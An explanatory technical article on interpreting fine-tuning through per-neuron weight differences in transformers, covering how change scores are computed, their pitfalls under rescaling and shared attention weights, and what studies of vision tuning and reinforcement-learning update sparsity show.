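# Using weight changes in individual neurons to find where fine-tuning stored a new skill

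## What is a neuron in a transformer, and what does fine-tuning do to it?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already had long, general training. Developers fine-tune a model to give it a new skill, such as answering questions about images, or to change how it behaves. The training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output (a small modern language model has about eight billion of them). It doesn't change the network's structure, so anyone who has the weights from before and after can subtract one set from the other to see how much each weight changed. In published comparisons, the weights of some neurons changed much more than those of the rest, and several researchers interpret these large changes as signs of where the new skill is stored. The method takes little compute because it only requires subtraction. How accurate this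 interpretation is depends partly on what counts as a neuron in these networks.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream.

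Each layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies and "writes to" the stream when it adds.

Attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, alternate with feed-forward layers (also known as MLP layers), which work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The formulas below leave out bias terms and the rescaling step before each layer.

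### The feed-forward neuron

In the original transformer design a feed-forward layer has two matrices. The first turns the input vector x into a longer list of numbers, a simple function f sets the negative ones to zero, and the second matrix brings the list back to the width of the stream. A feed-forward neuron is one entry of the longer list, together with the weights that read into it and the weights that write out of it. The output of the whole layer is a sum over neurons:

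FF(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i and vᵢ its output weights. The neuron's activation, f(kᵢ · x), varies with the input, while the weights stay fixed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer in the same form and notes that the number of neurons is typically four times the stream's width.

Most recent models use a gated version of this layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix and its simple function with two matrices whose outputs are multiplied together, and tried applying several functions to one of the outputs first. The SwiGLU variant uses Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. Because the gated layer has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by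 a third to keep the comparison fair. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU model had a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 1.636, against 1.677 for the standard layer. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among the models that use SwiGLU.

The usual names for the three matrices are gate, up and down projection, as in *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). Neuron i owns one vector from each: gᵢ from the gate matrix, uᵢ from the up matrix and dᵢ from the down matrix. It works in three steps:

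1. Take two dot products with the input, gᵢ · x and uᵢ · x.
2. Pass the gate product through Swish and multiply by the up product, which gives the activation aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x).
3. Add aᵢ dᵢ to the stream.

Suppose the gate product is 2 and the up product is 3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3 and the neuron adds 5.3 times its down vector. If the up product is −3 instead, the neuron subtracts the same amount. If the gate product is −4, Swish gives about −0.07 and the neuron contributes almost nothing, whatever dᵢ is. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that a neuron with the older activation function, which is never negative, cannot both add and subtract in this way. They also point out that reversing the signs of both uᵢ and dᵢ leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, even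 though it changes two thirds of the neuron's weights.

### Keys and values

The expectation that a single neuron holds something recognizable goes back largely to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, they proposed that a neuron's input weights act as a key, which responds to a particular pattern in the text, and that its output weights act as a value, which raises the scores of particular next tokens.

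"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested whether neurons respond to recognizable patterns in text, using ten neurons sampled from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each neuron, graduate students in language processing looked for repeated patterns in the 25 training fragments that activated it most. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the fragments. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, such as fragments that all end in "substitutes". From layer 10 upward, the patterns more often concerned topic. One neuron responded to text about television shows, and another to fragments ending in a time range. Only one person annotated each neuron, so the annotators may have counted some patterns too generously.

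The evidence for values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's final vocabulary matrix to rank tokens, then checked whether the top token matched the word following the text fragment that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to about 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but the great majority of neurons still had no match by this strict test. They suggest that lower layers may encode information differently, in which case projecting their output onto the vocabulary would mean little.

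Neurons also act together. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. So "this neuron detects a pattern and promotes a word" describes some neurons in upper layers fairly well, but the rest only loosely. In a gated layer, the key is also a pair of vectors, gᵢ and uᵢ, rather than the single vector that Geva and colleagues described.

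### Attention heads and the "attention neuron"

An attention layer consists of several heads that independently add their outputs to the stream. Elhage and colleagues describe each head through four matrices. The query and key matrices turn the stream at every position into a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, after normalization, gives the weight the head places on that other position. The value matrix turns the stream at each position into a value vector. The head takes the weighted sum of these value vectors, and the output matrix projects the sum back to the width of the stream.

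Attention layers have no neurons in the ordinary sense, so researchers have to define them. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) analyzed neurons in attention and feed-forward layers side by side. *Locate-then-Merge* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) defines the k-th attention neuron as the k-th row of the query, key and value matrices together with the k-th column of the output matrix. The value and output parts resemble a feed-forward neuron. A row of the value matrix produces one number per position, the head sums those numbers over positions, and the total scales one column of the output matrix. But no nonlinear function acts on the individual entries between value and output, so one could mix the value rows within a head, undo the mixing in the output columns, and get the same model. The attention neuron is therefore a unit by convention, and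 some researchers prefer a larger one. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses single neurons in feed-forward layers but whole heads in attention layers.

### The sizes in one real model

Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model from Meta, is a convenient example. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists its configuration: 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and 32 attention heads with 128 dimensions each. The heads share keys and values in groups of four, so there are only eight sets of those. The matrices of one layer then have these shapes:

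| Matrix | Rows × columns | Part that belongs to neuron k |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | row k |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | row k |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | column k |
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | row k |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | row k |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | row k |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | column k |

(Some papers, *Weight Patching* among them, write the matrices the other way round, so that their columns are the rows here.)

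The model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons with 12,288 weights each. Together, these make up about 5.6 billion weights, or 70 percent of the model's total. The attention matrices hold about 1.3 billion, and the two vocabulary matrices hold most of the rest.

The table also shows a problem with defining a neuron by its index. The query matrix has 4,096 rows and the key and value matrices have 1,024, so three quarters of the query rows have no key or value row with the same index. Even the rows that share an index mostly do not work together. For example, with the heads grouped in order, output column 2,000 gets its input from value row 464. Sun and colleagues faced the same sharing of keys and values, so they copied only the query and output parts of a head from one model to another.

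### Fine-tuning and the weight difference

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token on a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. In post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions, match human preferences and improve specific skills such as coding. Here, fine-tuning means any such later training, whether by the original developer or by someone else who has downloaded the weights. The base model is the model before fine-tuning, and the tuned model is the model after it.

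The main methods differ in what they train on. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with example answers, and training makes each token of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards or penalizes them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The Llama team used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They chose these over more complex reinforcement learning algorithms, which they considered less stable and harder to scale.

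Fine-tuning methods also differ in how many numbers they train. Full fine-tuning trains every weight. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the original matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the tuned matrix is W + BA. At rank 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix instead of 16.8 million. The change to every row is then a weighted sum of the same 16 vectors, so the rows cannot change as independently as they can under full fine-tuning.

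In either case, the weight difference is Δ = tuned weights − base weights, computed entry by entry. The subtraction is meaningful because both models have the same architecture and the tuned one started from the base one, so neuron 500 in layer 12 of the tuned model is the same neuron with altered weights. For a feed-forward neuron, Δ consists of three vectors, Δgᵢ, Δuᵢ and Δdᵢ. Changes to gᵢ and uᵢ alter which inputs activate the neuron and how strongly, while a change to dᵢ alters what it adds to the stream. For a given input x, the gate product shifts by Δgᵢ · x, so the same weight change can have a large effect on one input and none on another. A change score summarizes Δ as one number per neuron. The simplest score is the sum of the absolute differences.

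### The hypothesis

Yu and Ananiadou stated the idea most clearly while working on a problem with language models adapted to handle images. Developers often build such a model by connecting a finished language model to a vision encoder, which turns images into vectors, through a small connector. They then fine-tune the connector and the language model together on pairs of images and text. The model learns to deal with images but loses some of its ability with plain text, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

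Visual tuning lowered the average score on seven language benchmarks from 62.9 to 57.1 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 56.9 to 55.4 percent for Mistral 7B. Restoring the base model's weights while keeping the vision encoder and connector attached recovers the language scores but loses much of the visual skill. The average on six visual benchmarks fell from 64.8 to 48.6 percent for Llama and from 63.1 to 32.5 percent for Mistral. Much of the visual skill must therefore depend on Δ, the weight changes inside the language model.

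Yu and Ananiadou wanted to keep the part of Δ that carries vision and discard the part that hurts language. They hypothesized that neurons that change a lot during visual tuning are likely to store the new visual skill, and that small changes spread over many neurons add up to the loss of language ability. They call this "intuitive". They draw on earlier studies that tied facts, toxic language and arithmetic to particular neurons, and on the "lottery ticket" idea that a sparse part of a network can perform about as well as the whole.

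The hypothesis contains two claims. The first is that the new skill sits in the neurons that changed most. If so, copying only those neurons' changes into the base model should transfer most of the visual skill. The second is that the many small changes damage the older skills. If so, undoing them should restore the language scores, even with the large changes left in place. The abstract of *Locate-then-Merge* blurs the second claim somewhat by describing the small-change neurons as the ones that "likely encode general-purpose language skills". That is a claim about where the old skills are, and small changes could damage those skills even if these neurons don't store them.

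Either claim could be true without the other. A tuned model might keep its visual skill in a few hundred neurons, and those same neurons might also cause its worse results in mathematics. The claim about location would then be right and the claim about harm wrong. Or the visual skill might be spread thinly over all 458,752 feed-forward neurons, in which case removing the small changes to restore the language skills would also remove the visual skill.

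## How is a neuron's change score computed?

For a feed-forward neuron in a gated layer, the calculation takes four steps, none of which requires running the model:

1. Subtract the base model's gate, up and down matrices from the tuned model's.
2. For neuron i, collect row i of the gate difference, row i of the up difference and column i of the down difference.
3. Drop the signs and add up the entries.
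4. Sort the neurons by this sum and take the top few percent.

The third step gives the change score in the form that Yu and Ananiadou use:

C(i) = Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

Here j runs over all the weights that belong to neuron i, 12,288 of them in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Which checkpoints and which weights

The subtraction only makes sense if neuron i is the same neuron in both checkpoints (the files that hold a model's weights). Reordering a gated layer's neurons doesn't change the function it computes, as long as the gate rows, up rows and down columns are all reordered in the same way. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) states this as a formal property of SwiGLU layers. Two separately trained models can therefore hold similar neurons at different indices, and subtracting their weights would compare unrelated neurons.

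It's worth checking that the tuned model started from the base model, because using the wrong pair doesn't cause an obvious failure. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measured the stable rank of the difference between two unrelated checkpoints, which shows how many directions the change is spread over. As a fraction of the maximum, the stable rank was 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of a real fine-tuning update and far from the 0.336 of random noise.

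*Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) uses a simple measure of how much a weight matrix changed, the ratio ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖. Here W is the base matrix, ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus W, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. When *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, this ratio averaged less than 0.05 in six of eight model families and 0.110 to 0.156 in the Llama 3.2 models. Two unrelated matrices with entries of similar size would give a ratio of about 1.4.

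Some comparisons use two tuned models instead of a base model and a tuned one. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the weights of a general instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model from those of a mathematical one. Both descend from the same pre-trained model, so the result is the mathematical model's Δ minus the general model's Δ. A weight that both trainings raised by 0.03 gets a difference of zero. A weight that only the general training changed can show as large a difference as one that only the mathematical training changed.

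Researchers also differ on which weights to add together. Yu and Ananiadou define a feed-forward neuron across matrices, as in the steps above, but their plots show scores from single matrices (the up matrix of layer 31 and the query matrix of layer 1). *Let's Focus on Neuron* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as one row of one weight matrix, so one feed-forward neuron under Yu and Ananiadou's definition counts as several. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with false answers, measures the changes in a neuron's up weights and down weights separately.

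Jin and colleagues score "output channels". A channel is one row of any weight matrix and produces one number in that matrix's output. In the gate and up matrices, each row belongs to one neuron, but a row of the down matrix holds one weight from every neuron in the layer and sets one coordinate of what the layer adds to the residual stream. A list of the most-changed channels can therefore mix rows that belong to single neurons with rows that don't.

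Rows of different matrices also differ in length. In Llama 3.1 8B, a gate row has 4,096 weights and a down row has 14,336. If fine-tuning moved every weight by the same amount, the down row would have 3.5 times the gate row's sum of absolute differences. Researchers therefore have to correct for length before pooling such rows into one ranking, or else rank each matrix separately.

The choice between a joint score and a single-matrix score could matter a good deal. Sun and colleagues copied each neuron's tuned weights into the base model and ranked neurons by how well this restored an internal signal linked to following instructions. Repeating the ranking with only the gate weights or only the up weights recovered a substantial portion of the full ranking, while using only the down weights recovered much less. They ranked neurons by effect, not size of change, but the result is a reason to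 doubt that one matrix can represent the whole neuron.

### Other measures of size

C(i) is the L1 norm of the neuron's weight difference. Jin and colleagues use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which is larger for a few large changes than for many small ones with the same L1 norm. Suppose training moves one weight of a neuron by 0.08 and four weights of another neuron by 0.02 each. Both neurons have an L1 score of 0.08, but their L2 scores are 0.08 and 0.04.

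The L1 and L2 scores can differ much more in a real neuron. If all 12,288 weights move by 0.00001, the L1 score is 0.12, compared with 0.08 for a neuron in which a single weight moves by 0.08. The first neuron's L2 score is 0.001, about one seventieth of the second's. An L1 ranking therefore responds strongly to small changes spread across many weights. That is awkward for Yu and Ananiadou's hypothesis that widespread small changes are the harmful part of fine-tuning. They apply it to small changes spread across many neurons, but C(i) can't distinguish a neuron with many small weight changes from one with a few large ones.

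Neither norm accounts for how large the weights were before fine-tuning. *Reuse or Relearn?* divides the norm of the change by the norm of the base weights for whole matrices, and the same ratio can be computed for single neurons. *TopoTuner* (2026) instead divides each weight's change by that weight's base value and averages the results. It also counts the weights that moved by more than 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, fully fine-tuned on school math problems, 27.5 percent of the weights passed that threshold and the mean relative change was 26 percent. Weights that started near zero strongly affect this kind of average, since a weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0011 counts as a 1,000 percent change.

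Cosine similarity measures how much a row of weights has changed direction. It is the dot product of the old and new rows divided by the product of their lengths, and equals 1 if they point the same way. Xu and colleagues first fine-tune the whole model, for a limited number of steps if necessary, then compute this similarity for every row and select the rows with the lowest values. *H-Neurons* uses 1 minus the cosine, so that larger numbers mean more change.

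The following example applies four measures to three imaginary neurons with four weights each.

| Neuron | Base weights | Changes | L1 | L2 | L2 ÷ base norm | 1 − cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.08, 0, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.019 |

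The three neurons tie under L1. Neuron A ranks first under L2, and neuron C ranks first under both the relative norm and cosine similarity. Neuron B has a cosine of exactly 1 because its row grew by 2 percent without changing direction. Cosine similarity misses any change that only lengthens or shortens a row, even one that doubles every weight.

The cosine also has to be computed in a precise number format. When a change is small and at right angles to the old row, 1 minus the cosine is about ρ²/2, so a relative change (ρ) of 4.5 percent lowers the cosine only to 0.999. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* found cosines between 0.9997 and 1.0000 for the individual matrices in one layer of Qwen2.5 7B. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for model weights, there is no number between 0.996 and 1, so computing the similarities in that format would give nearly all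 rows in these matrices the same score.

### How the score relates to activation

The score puts a ceiling on Δgᵢ · x, the shift that a changed gate row causes in the gate product:

|Δgᵢ · x| ≤ Σⱼ |Δgᵢⱼ| |xⱼ| ≤ C(i) × maxⱼ |xⱼ|

The first inequality holds because terms of opposite sign can only cancel. The second replaces every entry of x with the largest one and relies on C(i) being at least as large as the gate row's share of it. The same bound applies to the up product. If C(i) is small and no entry of x is very large, the changes to this neuron's own input weights can't have shifted its products much.

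A high score doesn't guarantee a large shift in the product. The change Δ = (0.5, −0.5) has a score of 1, and it shifts the product by 1, the maximum, on the input (1, −1) but by 0 on the input (1, 1). In a real model, the shift is usually far below the maximum unless the change lines up with the inputs. Suppose all 4,096 entries of a gate row changed by the same amount δ, with signs unrelated to the input, and the input entries are all 1 or −1. The maximum shift is 4,096δ, but a typical shift is about 64δ, because sums of n random signs grow only with the square root of n. A neuron whose changes matched the input's signs would have the same score, but its product would shift by the full 4,096δ.

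The effect of a shift in the gate product depends on its starting value. Moving it from 0 to 1 raises Swish from 0 to 0.73, but moving it from −8 to −7 changes Swish by less than 0.004 and leaves the neuron effectively off. Similarly, the effect of a change Δdᵢ in the down column depends on the activation a. For a fixed a, the neuron's output changes by a Δdᵢ, which is zero when a is zero. Weight attribution is meant to account for such effects by multiplying each weight's change by the gradient of a skill measure.

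The tuned model also has changes in earlier layers, so the neuron no longer receives the same x. If the input changes by Δx, the full shift in the gate product is

Δgᵢ · x + gᵢ · Δx + Δgᵢ · Δx

Only the first and last terms involve a change in this neuron's gate weights, so a neuron with C(i) = 0 can still behave quite differently after fine-tuning if gᵢ · Δx is large. The ceiling above limits only the change that the neuron's own weights cause on a given input.

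Yu and Ananiadou make a stronger assumption about C(i) in one version of their merging method. They delete many of the entries in a neuron's Δ, then scale up the surviving ones until the score returns to its original value. They argue that this approximately restores the neuron's response if the entries of x are roughly uniform. Because C(i) discards signs, the argument also requires the surviving entries to have about the same balance of signs as the deleted ones. For example, if Δ is (0.4, −0.3, −0.3) and x is (1, 1, 1), the product is −0.2. Keeping only the largest entry and multiplying it by 2.5 restores the score to 1, but the product becomes 1.0, which has the wrong sign and is five times the original size.

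### Rescaling a neuron without changing the model

The score has another weakness, which comes from the structure of the gated layer. Multiplying a SwiGLU neuron's up row by a positive number a and dividing its down column by a leaves the output unchanged, because the neuron's activation becomes a times as large and each unit of activation adds 1/a as much to the residual stream. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the equations for the whole family of gated layers. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate row can't be rescaled this way, because doubling the input to Swish doesn't double its output.

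Suppose someone rescales neuron i in this way in both the base and the tuned model. Neither model's behavior changes, but the score becomes

C(i) = ‖Δgᵢ‖₁ + a ‖Δuᵢ‖₁ + ‖Δdᵢ‖₁ / a

where ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Take a neuron whose gate, up and down changes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 0.6. With a = 4 the score is 1.425. A neighbor with a score of 0.9 ranked above it before and ranks below it now. Because a can be as large as one likes, anyone could move any neuron with a changed up row to the top of the list.

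Rescaling only one of the two models makes the problem worse. If the up and down weights of a Llama 3.1 8B neuron have an average absolute value of 0.01, the absolute values in each set add up to about 41. Multiplying the tuned model's up row by 1.01 and dividing its down column by 1.01 would create a difference of about 0.8 between two neurons that do exactly the same thing.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied the same problem for gradient scores, which rank parts of a network by how strongly the loss (the training error) responds to their weights. Kim proved that rescaling the weights can produce any ranking of the components without changing the model's function. In one test, Kim rewrote a sentiment classifier in an equivalent form, then removed 22 attention heads from both the original and the rewritten version according to their gradient scores. The two selections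 differed in four heads. The two versions had made identical predictions before the pruning, but afterward one was 94.84 percent accurate and the other 50.92 percent. Kim didn't test change scores, but they depend on the scale of the weights in the same way.

How much this matters for ordinary comparisons is less clear, because fine-tuning doesn't deliberately rescale neurons by arbitrary factors. Kim measured the imbalance between paired projections in eight public models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to even them out. That suggests the distortion is modest in many cases, at least in attention layers. The risk is greater with compressed checkpoints, because some compression tools do this kind of rescaling to make weights easier to store in fewer bits. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) found that the scale of the starting weights can also affect how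 training proceeds in SwiGLU models.

Kim's simplest remedy is to balance the paired weights before measuring anything. For change scores, one could rescale each neuron in each model so that its up row and down column have equal norms, and then subtract. Another solution is to compare the up row and down column separately using cosine similarity, which doesn't change when either model is rescaled by a positive factor. Dividing each part's change by its own base norm also works if both models were rescaled by the same factor, but dividing the two parts' combined change by their combined base norm doesn't, because rescaling changes how much each part contributes. Cosine similarity still fails for the sign reversal described earlier (a = −1), which turns a similarity of 1 into −1.

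### Scoring attention under shared keys and values

A joint score adds up more weights for some attention neurons than for others, because the key and value matrices in Llama 3.1 8B have fewer rows than the query matrix. Neurons 0 to 1,023 each have a query row, a key row, a value row and an output column, for a total of 16,384 weights. The remaining 3,072 neurons each have only a query row and an output column, for a total of 8,192 weights. If every weight changed by the same amount, a neuron in the first group would score twice as high as one in the second.

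Even where all four parts exist, they mostly come from different heads. To find the value row that feeds output column k:

1. Divide k by 128, the number of rows per head. The whole part is the head number h and the remainder r is the position within that head.
2. Divide h by 4, the number of heads that share a set of keys and values, and keep the whole part, which gives the number of the set.
3. Multiply that number by 128 and add r.

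The joint score for "attention neuron" 464, for example, adds together changes in two separate groups of heads. Its query row and output column belong to head 3, but key row 464 and value row 464 are shared by heads 12 to 15. Output column 464 gets its input from value row 80 instead. Only the first 128 of the 4,096 indices, those of head 0, have all four parts used by the same head.

Even in a model without shared keys, query row k and output column k are functionally related only by belonging to the same head. Each query row supplies one term of a dot product, and the head adds up all 128 terms before computing how much attention to give each position. A change to one query row can therefore affect every output column of the head. Value rows and output columns are more closely linked, since each value row feeds one column in each head that uses it.

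Scoring each matrix separately avoids the false matches, as Yu and Ananiadou do in their plot of the query matrix. One could also pair a value row with the four output columns it feeds, or a key row with the four query rows that multiply it. Sun and colleagues use whole heads as the unit, which avoids row indices.

Attention also has a rescaling problem. Kim notes that multiplying a head's query weights by a number and dividing its key weights by the same number leaves the attention pattern unchanged, and that the value and output weights can be rescaled in a similar way. Heads that share keys and values have to be rescaled together. Rescaling the value weights against the output weights is a simple case of the mixing that makes the attention neuron a unit by convention.

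### Scoring a LoRA update

To score a LoRA update, one first has to multiply out its two factors, B and A. Kim gives the full update as

ΔW = (α / r) BA

where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant that the developer sets. For the gate and up matrices, neuron i's change is (α / r) times row i of B times the whole of A. For the down matrix, it is (α / r) times the whole of B times column i of A.

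A score computed directly from the factors B and A would be arbitrary, because many pairs of factors produce the same update BA. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves the update unchanged but doubles a score based on the norm of a neuron's row of B. More generally, BG and G⁻¹A produce the same update for any invertible r × r matrix G. Large factors can also cancel in the product. If a neuron's row of B is (1, −1) and the two rows of A are identical, the neuron's weights don't change, however large the entries of A are.

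Multiplying out takes little work, since one can compute the change one neuron at a time. For the L2 norm of a gate or up row, it isn't even necessary to form the row. If Bᵢ is row i of B, then

‖Bᵢ A‖² = Bᵢ (A Aᵀ) Bᵢᵀ

At rank 16, A Aᵀ is a 16 × 16 matrix that can be computed once and reused for every neuron. The L1 score has no such shortcut because it requires the individual entries of the weight change. Developers often attach LoRA factors to only some of the weight matrices, and the others contribute zero to the score whatever the task.

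The trained update may also differ from the change in the final model, because developers often merge it into the original weights and rounding can remove part of it. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) therefore uses cosine similarity to compare the trained update with the difference between the merged and original weights. It also reports the share of the total squared change in each type of module. In a 16-bit version of the model, 43 percent of that total was in the shared experts, which are feed-forward blocks that process every token. In a second version, which stores the shared experts in 4 bits, they did not change.

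## How concentrated are the changes?

Yu and Ananiadou compared Llama 3 8B with Llava-Next-Llama3, a vision-tuned model that started from it. They plotted the change scores of neurons in the up matrix of layer 31, the last or second-to-last of the network's 32 layers, and in the query matrix of layer 1, near the bottom. In both matrices, a small number of neurons changed much more than most, and they report similar trends in other modules and layers.

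They give only the plots, with no figure for how much of the total change those few neurons hold. A neuron can change much more than its neighbors and still account for very little of the total. Suppose 1 percent of the neurons each change three times as much as the rest. They would be obvious in a plot, but they would hold only 3 / (3 + 99), or 2.9 percent, of the total change. To hold half of it, each would have to change 99 times as much as an ordinary neuron. Jin and colleagues describe the distribution for the channels of two Qwen models as heavy-tailed, but that doesn't determine the share either.

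### What chance alone would produce

To judge whether a neuron's score is unusually high, one needs to know how much scores would vary by chance. Suppose each of the 4,096 weights in an up row changes independently, by an amount drawn from the same Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The absolute change then has a mean of about 0.80σ and a standard deviation of about 0.60σ. Adding up n of them multiplies the mean by n but the standard deviation only by √n, so the relative spread of the row scores is

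standard deviation / mean = √(π/2 − 1) / √n ≈ 0.756 / 64 ≈ 1.2 percent

Under these assumptions, the most changed of 14,336 rows would typically be about 5 percent above the mean, and the top 1 percent of rows would hold about 1.03 percent of the total change. A neuron 20 percent above the mean would be 17 standard deviations above it, so chance would not explain it.

Such an outlier rules out independent changes, but there was little reason to expect training to produce them. Training adjusts gate row i according to its gradient, which for one token of training text is the input vector x multiplied by a single number eᵢ, a measure of how strongly the loss responds to the neuron's gate product. After one plain training step on this token, the row's score would be proportional to |eᵢ|. If the numbers eᵢ came from a Gaussian, the scores would have a relative spread of 76 percent, regardless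 of row length. About a third of the neurons would score more than 20 percent above the mean, and one in sixty would exceed three times the mean. This toy model therefore produces large outliers even though no neuron has a special role in the skill. Real training combines many tokens, which can average out some of this variation.

The score also doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning, all of which come from the same Δ. A neuron that scores far above the rest might carry part of the visual skill, cause part of the language loss, or reflect the style of the training answers. It might also have no measurable effect, for example because it is rarely active on the test questions. Telling these possibilities apart requires changing the neuron's weights and measuring how the model's performance changes.

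### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

Visual tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often leaves most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven algorithms, reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of the weights, while the supervised stages they examined changed 85 to 94 percent. They count direct preference optimization (DPO) as reinforcement learning, although it trains on existing pairs of answers.

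The share of unchanged weights, called update sparsity, was 81.4 percent for the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model and 95.2 percent for the 70-billion-weight version. It was 86.0 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 training steps, so long training doesn't necessarily change most of the weights.

These percentages depend partly on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. With a cutoff of 0.0000001, the unchanged share falls from 96.0 to 71.8 percent for Eurus-7b-kto and from 80.8 to 52.5 percent for a mathematical Mistral model, but barely changes for DeepSeekMath 7B, from 68.5 to 68.1 percent. Another Mistral model in their appendix has only 53.2 percent unchanged weights at the 0.00001 cutoff, which is outside the headline range. Rounding in the 16-bit format can also erase small updates.

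A weight can move during training and then return to its starting value. In one run with PRIME, an algorithm that rewards the steps of a solution as well as the final answer, about 72 percent of the weights never received an update. Another 8 percent received updates that canceled out, and 20 percent ended with different values. Subtracting the starting weights from the final ones misses the 8 percent whose updates canceled out.

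Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mostly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce, so reinforcement learning may not be the main cause. Their supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on selected answers that resembled its own output left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only 6.8 percent unchanged in a Llama model and 7.7 percent in Zephyr 7B. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting behavior made little difference in their test (68.8 percent unchanged without it, 69.8 percent with it).

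### Do the same weights change each time?

If the changed weights marked the location of a skill, training the same model twice on the same examples should change mostly the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues did this with the 8-billion-weight Tulu model, varying only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7 percent of the weights, so two unrelated sets would overlap by 36.7 percent. The overlap was about 60.5 percent, well above chance, but about 40 percent of the weights that changed in one run didn't change in the other. If both runs learned the task equally well, the task can't have required all of those changes.

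Some overlap remained when the training was very different. Mukherjee and colleagues compared a DPO model and a PRIME model that had the same starting point but different data, seeds and algorithms. PRIME also changed 59.1 percent of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0 percent expected by chance. They interpret this overlap as a sign of partly transferable structure in the base model. But if a weight tends to change regardless of the training data, its change is weak evidence that a particular skill is stored there.

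The researchers also tested whether training only the changed weights is enough for learning. They returned to the starting model and trained it again with the same data and settings, but froze every weight that had been unchanged at the end of the full training run. The restricted model did slightly better than the fully trained one, averaging 41.9 percent against 40.3 percent across five tests with DPO, and scoring 72.2 percent against 69.8 percent on a set of 500 math problems with PRIME. The two final models also had nearly the same weights. With DPO, 94.0 percent of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, compared with 90.5 percent with PRIME, and all of them agreed to within 0.0001 with both methods.

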